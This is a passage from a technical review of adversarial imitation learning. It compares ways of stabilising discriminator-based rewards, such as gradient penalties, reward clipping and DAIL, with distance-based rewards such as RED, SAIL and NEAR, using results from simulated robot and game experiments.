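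Sohm and colleagues also tested whether cloning is a good starting point for reinforcement learning with rewards from the game. They compared random and cloned starting policies under a sparse reward, given only for goals, and a dense reward that added terms such as hitting the ball and the ball's distance to the opponent's goal. They trained each combination with five seeds.

| Reward | Starting policy | Episodes ending with the peg in its own goal | Average episode length (steps) | Goals per episode |
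|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Random | 34% | 97.9 | 0.123 |
| Sparse | Cloned | 13% | 136.3 | 0.138 |
| Dense | Random | 5.1% | 153.2 | 0.130 |
| Dense | Cloned | 6.7% | 149.9 | 0.128 |

With the sparse reward, two of the five randomly initialised policies put their peg in their own goal in about half of their episodes, while none of the cloned policies did so in more than 24 per cent. Because the random runs varied widely, only the difference in episode length was statistically clear. With the dense reward, cloning had no detectable effect. A cloned start may compensate for a reward that gives little early guidance, but these runs used no discriminator, so they can't show whether it would have made GAIL work.

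### Freezing the policy and training the discriminator

A discriminator's outputs change during training partly because the learner changes. Freezing the policy removes this cause. When Diwan and colleagues did this, AMP's rewards still varied widely over several independent runs, though less when the policy had trained for longer. The range of rewards also differed greatly between the policies frozen after 2, 5 and 10 million samples.

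The learned reward may vary because separate runs of the same policy visit different states, which should receive different rewards, or because the discriminator changes its score for the same state. To isolate the second cause, an experimenter can save one set of learner states and score it with each successive version of the discriminator.

The order of these scores matters more than their level. If the logits of three states fall from −1, −2 and −3 to −4, −5 and −6, their order is unchanged, and so is the best policy when the logit is the reward and episodes have a fixed length. If the logits instead change to −3, −2 and −1, their average stays the same but their order reverses, giving the learner the opposite guidance. Rank correlations between successive sets of scores distinguish the two cases.

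Diwan and colleagues also tested how easily a discriminator can separate the learner from the expert. They froze the walking policy after 0.5, 2 or 5 million samples and retrained the discriminator to distinguish its motion from 74 expert clips. Accuracy reached 100 per cent within 75 iterations in every case. The discriminator's output on the policy's motion quickly fell towards zero, as did the slope of its output with respect to its inputs. This matches the perfect-discriminator theorems of Arjovsky and Bottou.

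The result shows what happens when the discriminator trains against a fixed policy, whereas in ordinary AMP training the policy changes too. AMP still learned to walk, and in the same paper its average pose error was lower than that of the team's energy-based method on four of six motions. Diwan and colleagues say it is still unclear why adversarial methods perform comparably despite these problems. They suggest that the discriminator's constantly changing inputs may prevent it from perfectly separating the policy's motions from the demonstrations.

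### Training a policy on a frozen reward

The tests that take the most compute measure whether a policy improves when it trains on the learned reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze a learned reward, trained a new policy on it from random weights and evaluated that policy with the true reward. They learned the reward from preferences between pairs of behaviour clips, not from demonstrations. On a simulated running robot, training the original policy more between rounds of data collection improved that policy but made the new ones worse. They suspect that the data then contained too few examples of poor behaviour for the reward to guide an untrained policy well.

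*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) reports similar failures with a GAIL-like method, even with 100 demonstrations and an unchanged environment. A new policy trained on the final reward earned a negative score on the simulated Ant. On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, new policies plateaued well below the expert's level.

A learned reward can also be more useful than the performance of the policy trained with it suggests. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) learned rewards from 3,186 Arctic shipping voyages. One policy trained jointly with its reward reached the destination in 4.2 per cent of episodes, compared with 8.9 per cent for random movement. After the team froze that reward, new policies trained on it reached the destination in 59.2 per cent of episodes. New policies trained on GAIL's frozen reward did so in 61.7 per cent.

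The test needs to run long enough to show whether the policy exploits the reward. In the shipping study, a policy trained with a simpler linear reward reached the destination in 38.5 per cent of episodes at its peak, but this fell to 17.5 per cent as it learned to loiter in high-reward areas. The same reward had produced the most realistic routes in another test, so a good score on one measure did not guarantee a good score on the others.

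A learned reward may have been useful to the original learner even if a new policy trained on it from scratch fails. If GAIL succeeds completely, the expert and learner have the same occupancy measure, and the optimal discriminator outputs 0.5 at every state-action pair they visit. The final reward is then constant, so a new policy cannot learn anything from it, even though earlier versions of the discriminator guided the original learner successfully.

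To test whether the learned reward still helps the learner, the experimenter can freeze it and briefly train three copies of the current policy, one on the frozen reward, one on a constant reward and one on random noise. If the first copy improves no more than the other two on a separate measure of performance, the learned reward probably isn't guiding it, provided the policy's learning rate is high enough. All three copies need the same evaluation at a step chosen in advance. In Zhu and Wang's study, success during training peaked at 42 per cent with a random reward, so a temporary peak is weak evidence of imitation.

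Żołna and colleagues ran a control with a reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every learner frame. This reward cannot distinguish good learner behaviour from bad, yet the policy trained with it scored about half as high as their best method on the basic lifting task. The program also trained the policy on stored demonstrations, which may explain why the policy learned anything. When the two irrelevant blocks were present, the control failed completely. A moderate score can therefore come from other parts of the program, even when the reward does not rank the learner's behaviour.

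### Reading the signs

High discriminator accuracy is normal early in training. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) notes that discriminators can quickly become overconfident while the policy's motion is still far from the expert's. The reward's variation within a batch helps show whether the high accuracy is harmful. In a video-generation experiment, *On-Policy Adversarial Flow Distillation for Autoregressive Video Generation* (2026) found that a discriminator with too high a learning rate gave the whole batch rewards near zero, which weakened the learner's updates. Too low a learning rate also made the reward worse.

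Accuracy near 50 per cent is equally ambiguous. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes how to compare two sets of samples by training a classifier on one part of the data and measuring its accuracy on the rest. If the distributions are equal, this held-out accuracy should be close to chance, but it can also be close to chance because the classifier failed to find a real difference. For imitation data, the held-out part should again consist of whole episodes.

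| Sign | Possible explanations | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy near 100% | The learner is far from the expert; the discriminator memorised the demonstrations; it uses an irrelevant cue | Measure distances to the demonstrations, then score held-out expert episodes and the first frames. Check the ordering of learner episodes in every case |
| Accuracy near 50% | The learner matches the expert; the discriminator is undertrained or restricted; its inputs omit an important difference | Train a new discriminator on fixed data and test it on held-out episodes. If accuracy stays near 50% but the task score is poor, add inputs |
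| Narrow logit span | The learner is close to the expert; regularisation or too little training flattens the output; another input dominates | Check the task score, then vary each input separately, including actions. Compare the span with the reward's other variation |
| Unstable reward | The policy visits different states in each run; the discriminator shifts all its scores; it changes their order | Score one fixed set of states with successive discriminators and compare both the levels and the rank order |

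## Adjusting the discriminator and the reward computed from it

The easiest repairs keep adversarial training and change either how the discriminator learns or how its output becomes a reward. They can keep the reward informative just outside the demonstrated states, where the learner has to distinguish small errors from larger ones. Most have little effect far from the demonstrations.

### Limiting the discriminator's slope

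A gradient penalty discourages the discriminator from changing steeply between similar inputs. It adds this term to the discriminator's loss:

η E_{x∼ζ}[(‖∇D(x)‖ − k)²].

Here x is a state-action pair, k is the target slope, η is the weight of the penalty, and ζ is the distribution of points where the program measures the slope. In the standard version, which comes from image generation, k is 1 and each point lies at a random position on the straight line between an expert sample and a learner sample.

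If the discriminator's slope never exceeds k and its output at a demonstrated point is D_E, its output at distance d from that point is at least D_E − kd. With k = 1 and D_E = 0.9, a point 0.2 away must score at least 0.7, even if the discriminator could otherwise separate the two points easily. The bound guarantees nothing beyond a distance of 0.9. In the walking robot's scaled features, a torso one metre too low is 50 units from the expert's, so limiting the slope helps with small deviations but not with falls.

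Limiting the slope of the logit extends the region where the reward is graded. In the earlier example on a line, the optimal discriminator gave learner one a reward of 0 at both positions −1 and −2. If the logit can change by at most 1 per step, the optimal logits at those positions are also −1 and −2, and GAIL's rewards stay at 0.31 and 0.13 however long the discriminator trains. At very negative logits, such differences nearly vanish under GAIL's formula but remain under AIRL's, so how far the reward can guide the learner depends on the reward formula as well as the slope penalty.

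The penalty directly constrains the discriminator only along the lines where the program measures the slope, so unvisited states elsewhere can still receive arbitrary scores. The straight line from a fallen robot to an upright one passes through impossible poses, so a reward that rises along it may not help the robot learn to get up. Each discriminator update also takes more computation because the program has to differentiate the slope.

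Spectral normalisation rescales each layer's weights so that the layer cannot increase the distance between two inputs. With the usual activation functions, this limits the slope of the discriminator's output everywhere, including in unvisited states. It can also make the output so flat that the discriminator barely separates good behaviour from bad.

### Evidence for and against the gradient penalty

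*Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) tested the penalty on six simulated bodies. (A function is Lipschitz-continuous if its slope has an upper limit.) The paper's method, SAM, trains a deterministic policy and a discriminator on a replay buffer. By default, it used ten demonstrations, each thinned to about 50 state-action pairs. Without the penalty, the learner earned almost no reward. Spectral normalisation helped slightly, and adding random noise to the expert's labels helped more, but the learner's return remained far below the expert's. With the penalty, it came close to the expert's. The paper concluded that the penalty was both necessary and sufficient in its set-up.

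The penalty mattered much less in ordinary GAIL, which discards old samples. Without the penalty, GAIL reached its best performance sooner on Ant and HalfCheetah but later on Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid.

Blondé and colleagues attribute the difference to bootstrapping, in which a network learns to estimate the value of one step partly from its own estimate for a later step. An overfitted discriminator gives narrow peaks of reward at the demonstrated points. Bootstrapping copies these peaks into the value estimates, and the policy then overfits to them. They proved that if the reward's slope is at most δ, the slope of the true value function is at most

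δ / √(1 − γ²C),

where C measures how strongly small changes in the state and action affect the next state and action. With γ = 0.99 and C = 1, the limit is about 7.1δ. It becomes infinite once C reaches about 1.02. A robot that is losing its balance amplifies small differences, so the theorem may give no useful limit in the states where the learner is leaving the demonstrations.

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, a much larger study, revised the claim that the penalty is necessary. It trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, five with simulated walkers and runners and five with a robotic hand. Two of the hand tasks used human demonstrations. The main experiment varied 43 settings at random. For each option, the study reported the 95th percentile of performance, which is roughly the performance to expect from the best of 13 random configurations.

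Spectral normalisation performed best overall. The gradient penalty did slightly worse, on par with two standard supervised-learning techniques: dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and weight decay, which shrinks its weights. On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, which Blondé and colleagues had also used, well-tuned agents performed excellently with no explicit regulariser. Regularisation mattered more on Humanoid and the hand tasks.

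In a later revision of their paper, Blondé and colleagues replied that dropout and weight decay also limit the discriminator's slope, though less directly. Both sets of results fit the weaker claim that the discriminator needs some form of regularisation. The results still conflict on spectral normalisation, which failed in one study and did best in the other, probably because the larger study varied the other settings together with the regulariser, while Blondé and colleagues used one base configuration.

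The ranking also depends on the task. Chirra and colleagues applied the larger study's regulariser settings to three small arcade games, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. GAIL scored 0.85 without a regulariser, 0.73 with a gradient penalty and 0.32 with spectral normalisation. Regulariser settings that work for simulated robots may therefore need retuning for other tasks.

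### Smaller and slower discriminators

Lowering the discriminator's learning rate adds no computation per step. In the 500,000-agent study, the best discriminator learning rate without a regulariser was 10⁻⁶, which is 100 to 300 times lower than the best policy learning rate. The study suggests that such slow learning itself acts as a regulariser. Agents with a gradient penalty, spectral normalisation, dropout or weight decay were much less sensitive to the discriminator's learning rate, so these techniques also reduce the need to tune it.

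Smaller networks also helped. A single hidden layer gave the best results on every task, and narrower layers did better with human demonstrations. A small network cannot easily memorise individual demonstrated points, so its scores tend to change more gradually between them. A network that is too small may fail to distinguish a stable stride from one that leads to a fall.

The evidence for updating the discriminator less often is weaker. Doubling its number of updates slightly improved performance on the hand tasks. Some programs stop updating the discriminator when its accuracy exceeds a threshold. Sohm and colleagues used a threshold of 75 per cent in their table-game experiment, and the learner still played passively. A threshold controls how many samples the discriminator classifies correctly, but not whether it ranks the learner's states correctly. While the discriminator is frozen,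 its errors also go uncorrected, and the policy can exploit them.

### Clipping large rewards

GAIL's reward has no upper limit, since −log(1 − D) goes to infinity as D approaches 1. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied deterministic policies trained with such rewards. They ran each method 11 times on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. On average, more than 36 per cent of the deterministic-policy runs failed, usually from early in training. Stochastic policies always converged, but took about ten times as long. At a 36 per cent failure rate, a test with three seeds would have no failures 26 per cent of the time, and so would miss the problem.

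In several failed runs, the discriminator scored the learner's behaviour close to 1 even though the learner's return was near zero. The team's remedy, CREDO, caps the reward at 5. The cap made failures less common and preserved most of the deterministic policy's speed.

A reward of 5 corresponds to D = 0.9933, so CREDO's cap changes nothing below that score. In states that only the learner visits, the optimal discriminator outputs 0, so the cap has no effect. It helps only when a trained discriminator wrongly gives an unfamiliar state a very high score. That state can still attract the learner, but its reward is limited.

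Wang and colleagues also argue that AIRL's reward is safer because it exceeds any given cap over a smaller range of D. AIRL's range is smaller, but at a cap of 5 it starts at 0.99331 and GAIL's starts at 0.99326, a difference too small to explain much. In the 500,000-agent study, clipping greatly helped FAIRL, whose penalties grow exponentially, but it helped GAIL's reward only slightly and the others not at all.

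### Choosing among the standard rewards

The same study found that AIRL's reward worked best with demonstrations from trained policies, provided that the program used absorbing states. GAIL's reward worked best with human demonstrations. The human demonstrators could end an episode when they considered the task finished, but the learner always had to act for 200 steps, so it may have been unable to match them exactly. The study suggests that GAIL did better because its divergence, the Jensen–Shannon, is bounded, whereas AIRL's becomes infinite if the learner visits a state the expert never does. This is a reason to prefer GAIL's reward when the learner's body or action limits differ from the demonstrator's, although the evidence comes from only two tasks.

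Blondé and colleagues found that GAIL's reward worked far better than AIRL's, even with demonstrations from trained policies. Their analysis suggests that the difference comes from the rewards' slopes. If the slope of D is at most k, the slope of GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is at most k/(1 − D), while the slope of log D can reach k/D. At D = 0.01, these limits are 1.01k and 100k. AIRL's reward is the sum of these two terms, so it can be very steep where the discriminator confidently classifies samples as the learner's. This preserves differences between bad states but also amplifies the discriminator's errors there, so neither reward is a safe default, and the choice needs testing together with the regulariser.

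### A reward function found by automated search

Chirra and colleagues treat the estimation of the density ratio and the assignment of the reward as separate stages. They kept the first stage fixed and used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to search for a better function for the second:

1. The search started with the four standard functions, from GAIL, AIRL, FAIRL and the GAIL heuristic.
2. In each round, the program picked 20 pairs of functions and gave the language model their code and scores. The model wrote one new function for each pair.
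3. The program trained policies with each new function and measured the Wasserstein distance between their behaviour and the demonstrations.
4. The ten functions with the smallest distances went into the next round.

Ten rounds tested 200 functions in about three hours, all on a simplified version of the arcade game Space Invaders from the MinAtar suite. The best one was

r(ℓ) = 0.5 σ(ℓ)(tanh(ℓ) + 1),

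where σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)). This simplifies to σ(ℓ)σ(2ℓ). The reward lies between 0 and 1, and the team calls the resulting method Discovered Adversarial Imitation Learning, or DAIL.

| Logit ℓ | −5 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL's reward | 0.0067 | 0.127 | 0.313 | 0.693 | 1.313 |
| DAIL's reward | 0.0000003 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.250 | 0.644 |

On Space Invaders, DAIL reduced the Wasserstein distance by 20 per cent compared with GAIL and raised the normalised return by 12.5 per cent. It kept its advantage over GAIL on that game with a different reinforcement learning algorithm. DAIL also clearly outperformed the standard functions on two other MinAtar games. On Brax, a suite of simulated bodies, it had the highest average score but a slightly lower median than AIRL, which beat it on a reaching task.

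The team attributes DAIL's greater stability to how it rewards the logits seen in training, which lay mostly between −1 and 0. Those near −2 came from almost random behaviour. GAIL's reward at −2 is still 0.127, so the policy gets a noticeable reward for poor actions. DAIL's reward is almost zero below about −1.8 but rises steeply between −1 and 0, where the learner's better behaviour lies. On HalfCheetah, policies trained with DAIL became less random than those trained with GAIL, much like a policy trained on the true reward. This is weak evidence on its own, since a policy can also become confident in a bad action. A more direct test compared DAIL's reward function with each of its two factors used alone. The full function performed best, and σ(ℓ), the flattest of the three, performed worst.

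DAIL's reward gives even less guidance than GAIL's to a learner outside the expert's support, such as a robot on the floor. At very negative logits, DAIL's reward shrinks as the cube of the density ratio, while GAIL's shrinks only in proportion to it. DAIL's advantage therefore depends on the learner's states already overlapping with the expert's. Its reward is also always positive, so it can favour longer episodes regardless of how well the learner imitates the expert.

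DAIL also depends on the scale of the logits, which the discriminator's regulariser affects. If a stronger regulariser halved every logit, a state's logit of −2 would become −1 and its reward would be 15 times as large. In the arcade games, DAIL beat GAIL with weight decay, spectral normalisation and a gradient penalty. It did worse with no regulariser and with an entropy bonus, which discourages confident outputs. A second search on Space Invaders found functions of similar shape, and a search on another game ranked DAIL's function among its top five. But the function does not correspond to a known divergence, so there is no guarantee that the learner will converge to the expert.

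### Current practice in humanoid motion

AMP is still a common starting point for simulated humanoids. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (Mo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that uses GAIL's reward and replaces AMP's original target scores of 1 and −1 with a standard classification loss. It notes that implementations may add a gradient penalty or a logit regulariser.

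The discriminator's inputs matter as much as these regularisers. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations*, a 2025 survey, notes that a discriminator with too few features may miss important differences, while one with too many can quickly overfit and saturate. Scaling a feature up makes the discriminator more sensitive to it, much as raising its weight would in a hand-written reward. The effect of a slope limit also depends on this scaling. The 500,000-agent study found that normalising the inputs could improve or worsen performance, and often affected it more than the choice of reward function did.

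The survey compares AMP and its descendants with feature-based methods, which directly measure how far the character's pose and speed are from a matching frame of the recording. Feature-based rewards are dense, easy to interpret, and good at reproducing fine details of a motion. But the program has to align the character with the recording in time, and close tracking leaves less room to adapt the motion to a task. Adversarial rewards are coarser and less stable, but they work with large, unsorted collections of clips and combine more flexibly with task rewards. The survey recommends choosing according to the task.

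Large collections of clips create a further problem because AMP compares the learner with all the clips at once, even if only some suit the present situation. A humanoid whose target is behind it needs to turn, but if most of the clips show walking forwards, the reward favours walking forwards. Mo and colleagues train an extra network to estimate how relevant each clip is to the current task context, such as the target's position. The network learns from the learner's own movements that turned out better than expected, and a second loss ties it to the recorded clips. Relevant clips then get more weight in training a small, context-dependent correction to the discriminator's logit.

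The method raised the average task return over three seeds on all five humanoid tasks, for example from 299 to 480 for steering and from 424 to 458 for dodging a ball. When the team made every walking clip 100 times as common, return on a target-reaching task fell by 11.5 per cent for AMP and 2.8 per cent for the new method. These figures measure only task success, because the team did not directly evaluate motion quality.

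The method replaces the expert distribution p_E(x) with w(c, x)p_E(x), where w is the relevance of clip x in context c. This weighting can direct the learner towards neglected parts of the demonstrations. But the product is zero wherever p_E is zero, so, as Mo and colleagues acknowledge, the method cannot supply behaviour that the recordings lack. If no clip shows a character getting up, the discriminator has no example for guiding a fallen humanoid back to its feet.

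### An order for trying the changes

The following order starts with the changes that take the least work:

1. Check the inputs. Remove irrelevant cues, put the features on comparable scales and compare fixed normalisation with none.
2. Use one hidden layer and try discriminator learning rates from the policy's rate down to a hundredth of it or lower.
3. Add a gradient penalty with k = 1 and η = 1, which worked well across most tasks in the 500,000-agent study. Do this first if the program uses a replay buffer. If it doesn't help, try spectral normalisation, dropout or weight decay, and retune the learning rate each time.
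4. Handle the ends of episodes correctly, then compare GAIL's reward with AIRL's. Clip the reward only if the log shows rare, very large values.
5. Try DAIL's function if the learner already overlaps with the expert but improves erratically.

Each change needs several seeds and the same ranking test on recent learner episodes. Suppose the learned reward initially ranks 52 per cent of episode pairs correctly. If a gradient penalty raises this to 75 per cent and the learner starts to improve, the discriminator was probably the main problem. If the share stays near 50 per cent after all five steps, the discriminator does not usefully rank episodes in the states the learner visits, and the reward needs a different basis, such as distance to the demonstrations. If the ranking becomes accurate but the learner still doesn't improve, even with a higher policy learning rate, the learner probably isn't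 finding the better states, and its starting states or exploration method should change next.

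## Rewarding closeness to the demonstrations instead

An ideal discriminator can give a near miss and a complete failure the same reward, whereas a reward for closeness to the demonstrations can rank the two. To help a learner that has left the demonstrated states, this reward has to keep changing with distance, and the states it treats as close have to be ones the learner can easily return from. For example, a robot that has fallen over learns nothing from a reward that is equally low in every fallen pose. If the reward is higher in poses the robot can't get up from, the robot learns to move into those poses.

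### A fixed score from a random network

*Random Expert Distillation* (RED) fits its reward to the demonstrations once, before the policy trains. It estimates how familiar a state-action pair is from how well one network copies another there:

1. Create a network f with random weights and leave it untrained. It converts each state-action pair into a list of numbers.
2. Train a second network, the predictor f̂, to output the same numbers on the demonstrated pairs.
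3. For any other pair, measure the predictor's squared error, L(s, a) = ‖f̂(s, a) − f(s, a)‖².
4. Train the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward r(s, a) = exp(−σL(s, a)). Choose the constant σ so that most demonstrated pairs receive a reward close to 1.

The outputs of f are arbitrary, so the predictor should match them only near the pairs it trained on. The idea comes from kernel methods, which can define a distribution's support as the points where a certain projection error is zero. A single random function can also have zero error outside the support by coincidence, so RED compares several outputs. The kernel method's guarantees do not apply to the neural network version. A powerful enough predictor could copy f everywhere, which would give every pair a reward of 1, but this did not happen in the paper's experiments.

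If the robot chose from a few discrete actions, a reward of 1 for the expert's action and 0 for all others would be enough, because random exploration would eventually find the right action. With continuous torques, random exploration would almost never find it. RED's graded score also rewards actions similar to the expert's.

The paper tested RED on a simulated car with a single demonstration from a human driver. The car had to follow a straight three-lane track with obstacles, and its state was mostly laser distance readings. Every policy started from behavioral cloning of the demonstration. The table gives the distance travelled without a collision over five runs.

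| Method | Mean distance | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 795 | 1,576 |
| Behavioural cloning | 1,033 | 1,956 |
| RED | 4,825 | 7,485 |
| Expert | 7,485 | 7,485 |

GAIL did worse than the cloned policy it started from. During training, it often lost the ability to avoid an obstacle after the discriminator's reward changed. RED's reward stayed fixed and was close to zero in collisions and near-collisions, although the demonstration contained none. But RED also penalized episodes that ended in a low-scoring state, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the learned reward. Starting from a cloned policy also placed the learner near the demonstration, where RED's score is most useful.

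RED's results were mixed on simulated control tasks with four full demonstrations. On Walker2d, it scored 4,481 with a standard deviation of 21, while GAIL scored 4,878 with a standard deviation of 2,848. On HalfCheetah, RED scored 3,072 and GAIL scored 4,516. RED had to start from a policy trained by behavioral cloning on HalfCheetah and Ant, whereas GAIL could start from random weights. The paper tentatively attributes this difference to GAIL's changing reward.

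The exponential in RED's reward also explains why a distant learner gets little help. Suppose the predictor's errors for the walking robot are as follows:

| State-action pair | Error L | Reward at σ = 50 | Reward at σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | 0.001 | 0.951 | 0.995 |
| Small stumble | 0.02 | 0.368 | 0.905 |
| Fall | 0.2 | 0.00005 | 0.368 |
| Worse fall | 0.4 | 0.000000002 | 0.135 |

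At σ = 50, the reward clearly separates the expert's gait from a stumble, but the two falls get almost the same reward. At σ = 5, the two falls get different rewards, but a stumble lowers the reward by only 0.09 per step. No single σ works well at both distances. The right value also varies greatly between tasks. Blondé, Candido Ramos and Kalousis (2026) note in *Noise-Guided Transport* that RED's settings for this constant range from 250 to 250,000.

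The table relies on the assumption that the error grows with distance, which training does not guarantee. Even inside the support, a learner can earn as much by repeating a small part of the demonstration as by reproducing all of it, because RED's reward is close to 1 at every demonstrated pair, however often the expert visits that pair. The reward is also never negative, which can encourage the learner to prolong an episode.

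### Combining the score with a discriminator

Wang and colleagues multiply RED's score by a discriminator's output in a method called support-weighted adversarial imitation learning, or SAIL:

r(s, a) = exp(−σL(s, a)) × D(s, a).

The program first fits RED's two networks to the demonstrations and freezes them. It then runs GAIL's usual loop, using the product of RED's score and the discriminator's score as the reward. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so the product is low whenever either is low. An unfamiliar action therefore cannot get a high reward just because the discriminator wrongly scores it close to 1.

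Multiplying the two scores matters because a large error in either one would carry over to a sum. Adding them also performed noticeably worse in Wang and colleagues' preliminary tests. They prove that SAIL identifies pairs outside the support at least as fast as the better of its two components. The proof assumes a learning rate for GAIL that nobody had established, so it compares the methods but doesn't show how many demonstrations either needs.

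The experiments kept every twentieth step of each demonstration and used 80 episodes for Humanoid and four for each of the other bodies. Each return below is the average over 50 test episodes for the best of five training seeds.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RED | −0.2 | 1,005 | 6,012 |
| GAIL | 4,605 | 1,013 | 8,781 |
| GAIL with D as the reward | 4,510 | 3,413 | 10,133 |
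| SAIL | 4,632 | 4,176 | 10,590 |
| Expert | 4,160 | 4,821 | 10,413 |

On Ant, SAIL scored four times as high as GAIL. About three quarters of the improvement came from replacing GAIL's unbounded reward with the bounded reward D, and the rest came from the support score. On Humanoid, the support score made the policy more reliable. GAIL with the bounded reward still fell occasionally, and its returns had a standard deviation of 1,859, compared with 52 for SAIL.

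RED alone failed completely on HalfCheetah. It had scored 3,072 on that task with full episodes and a cloned starting policy, so the thinned data may not be the only reason it failed. SAIL still matched GAIL there, so the product worked as a reward even though the support score was too poor to train a policy by itself.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether SAIL reduces survival bias. They used Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags, and gave the learner ten human demonstrations. When a crash ended the episode, as it normally does, both GAIL and SAIL learned to land. The team then removed every early ending, so the learner had to learn from the demonstrations to stay still after landing. SAIL averaged 257, slightly above the expert's 254, while RED averaged −39. GAIL was tested with its usual reward and with the bounded one. One version averaged 170 and the other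 −69, but it is unclear which is which because the two figures are swapped between the paper's main table and its appendix.

GAIL sometimes landed and sometimes hovered near the goal, collecting positive rewards. SAIL gave a much higher reward for doing nothing after touchdown, which made landing more attractive. In another version of the task, where only a successful landing ended the episode, GAIL scored −7 without absorbing states and 110 with them, while SAIL with the unbounded reward scored 261 without them. But all the adversarial methods, including SAIL, alternated between hovering and landing during training, so SAIL reduces the bias toward hovering but doesn't remove it.

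SAIL mainly discourages a learner near the demonstrations from leaving them. It does not help a learner that is already far away, because its reward can never exceed RED's score and so fades at least as quickly outside the demonstrated states.

### Energies at many noise levels

RED's difficulty with σ suggests using a wide scale while the learner is far away and a narrow one when it gets close. Diwan and colleagues built noise-conditioned energy-based annealed rewards (NEAR) on this idea. The reward is an energy that approximates the logarithm of the expert's probability density after noise is added. They reverse the usual sign, so a higher energy means a more expert-like transition.

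A logarithm does not flatten out as RED's exponential does. If noise of width σ surrounds a single demonstrated point, the log density at distance d is −d²/(2σ²) plus a constant. At σ = 20, points 50 and 60 units away still differ by about 1.4. The method works as follows:

1. Take a recorded transition x and one of 50 noise levels, spaced geometrically from σ = 20 to 0.01. Add Gaussian noise of that width to obtain x′.
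2. Train the energy network e so that its gradient at x′ approaches (x − x′)/σ², which points from the noisy transition back to the recorded one. This technique is called denoising score matching.
3. Freeze the network and start training the policy with the energy at σ = 20 as its reward.
4. Compare the average energy of the learner's recent transitions with the average just after the last change of level. If it has risen by more than a set fraction, move to the next narrower level. If it has fallen by more than that fraction, go back to the wider one.

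The largest σ must be wide enough for the noisy training data to cover the states a very poor policy visits. In the walking robot's scaled features, lowering the torso by one metre moves the state 50 units, while noise of width 20 on each of 17 features typically moves it further, about 80 units. At σ = 0.01, the noisy data would never come near a fall, so the network's output for fallen states would again be an extrapolation.

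The published version of NEAR only partly carries out this plan. It defines the energy at level σ as the output of a single network divided by σ, so moving to the next level multiplies every energy by about 1.17 without changing how transitions rank. This rescaling can still affect learning, because the program subtracts a recent average from the reward, divides by ten and applies the tanh function, which compresses large differences. The unchanged ranking may be why annealing had little effect on most of the motions Diwan and colleagues tested. Compared with a fixed level of about 9.2, annealing changed the pose error on walking from 0.49 to 0.51 and left it at 0.62 on running. It reduced the error on a one-legged crane pose from 1.38 to 0.94, but the fixed-level runs varied widely.

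The main comparison was with AMP on a simulated humanoid, using five training runs for each motion. The pose error is the average distance in metres between the learner's body parts and those in the recording, after the program aligns the two in time.

| Motion | Recorded clips | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
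| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

NEAR and AMP perform about equally well when there are many clips, but AMP is clearly better when there is only one. Diwan and colleagues explain that NEAR has to estimate the expert's whole distribution, which is difficult from a single clip, while AMP's discriminator only has to separate two sets of samples.

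NEAR's motions were closer to the expert's in smoothness on four of the six tasks, but that measure can mislead because a character that barely moves can easily be smooth. On the mummy walk, NEAR's smoothness score was almost identical to the expert's, yet its humanoid moved at 0.33 metres per second and the expert at 0.73. On ordinary walking, NEAR's speed of 1.25 metres per second was much closer to the expert's 1.31 than AMP's 1.87 was.

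These experiments do not test recovery from distant states. Episodes started in random poses from the recordings and ended when the humanoid fell, so the learner spent little time far from the demonstrations. The evaluation also used only the 20 highest-scoring episodes of each run. Diwan and colleagues report that the return often dropped when the program switched between narrow noise levels. They also report that policies could get stuck if the recordings contained the same transitions in both directions, as a clip of someone swaying back and forth might.

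### The Wasserstein distance as a reward

The Wasserstein distance offers a way to keep the reward graded without choosing a noise level. It can be written in a form called the Kantorovich–Rubinstein dual:

W(ρ_π, ρ_E) = max over f: E_learner[f(x)] − E_expert[f(x)], with |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ c(x, y) for all x and y.

Here c(x, y) is the distance between two points. The function f should be high where the learner goes and low where the expert goes, so the policy's reward is −f. Without the constraint, f could separate the two by any amount and the maximum would be infinite. This Lipschitz constraint forces the reward to change gradually between them.

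In the earlier example on a line, f(x) = −x attains the maximum for both learners and gives the distances of 1.5 and 1.25. The reward is then x, so a learner at −2 earns more by stepping to −1, a move that GAIL's optimal discriminator did not reward. However, the reward isn't reliable beyond +2, because neither policy goes there and so the maximisation does not determine f.

Most programs use a neural network for f and encourage the constraint with a gradient penalty. The penalty measures the slope with respect to the network's inputs, which makes c the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between those inputs.

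Euclidean distance can be misleading because it ignores how the learner can move. Suppose a ball in a maze is one unit from the expert's path but on the other side of a wall, and the way round is ten units long. Another ball is three units away in an open corridor. The first is closer in coordinates, but the second can reach the path sooner. The same problem arises with the walking robot. A robot falling forwards too fast to recover may have joint angles closer to the expert's than a robot in a deep crouch, which can recover by straightening its legs.

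### Adding the learner's samples to the random-network score

Blondé and colleagues combine the Wasserstein objective with RED's pair of networks. They argue that RED falls short because it trains only on examples of good behaviour and never adjusts to what the learner does. Their method, Noise-Guided Transport (NGT), uses the learner's samples as negative examples. Let h(x) be the predictor's error at x, measured with a suitable loss. NGT minimises

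E_expert[h(x)] − E_learner[h(x)],

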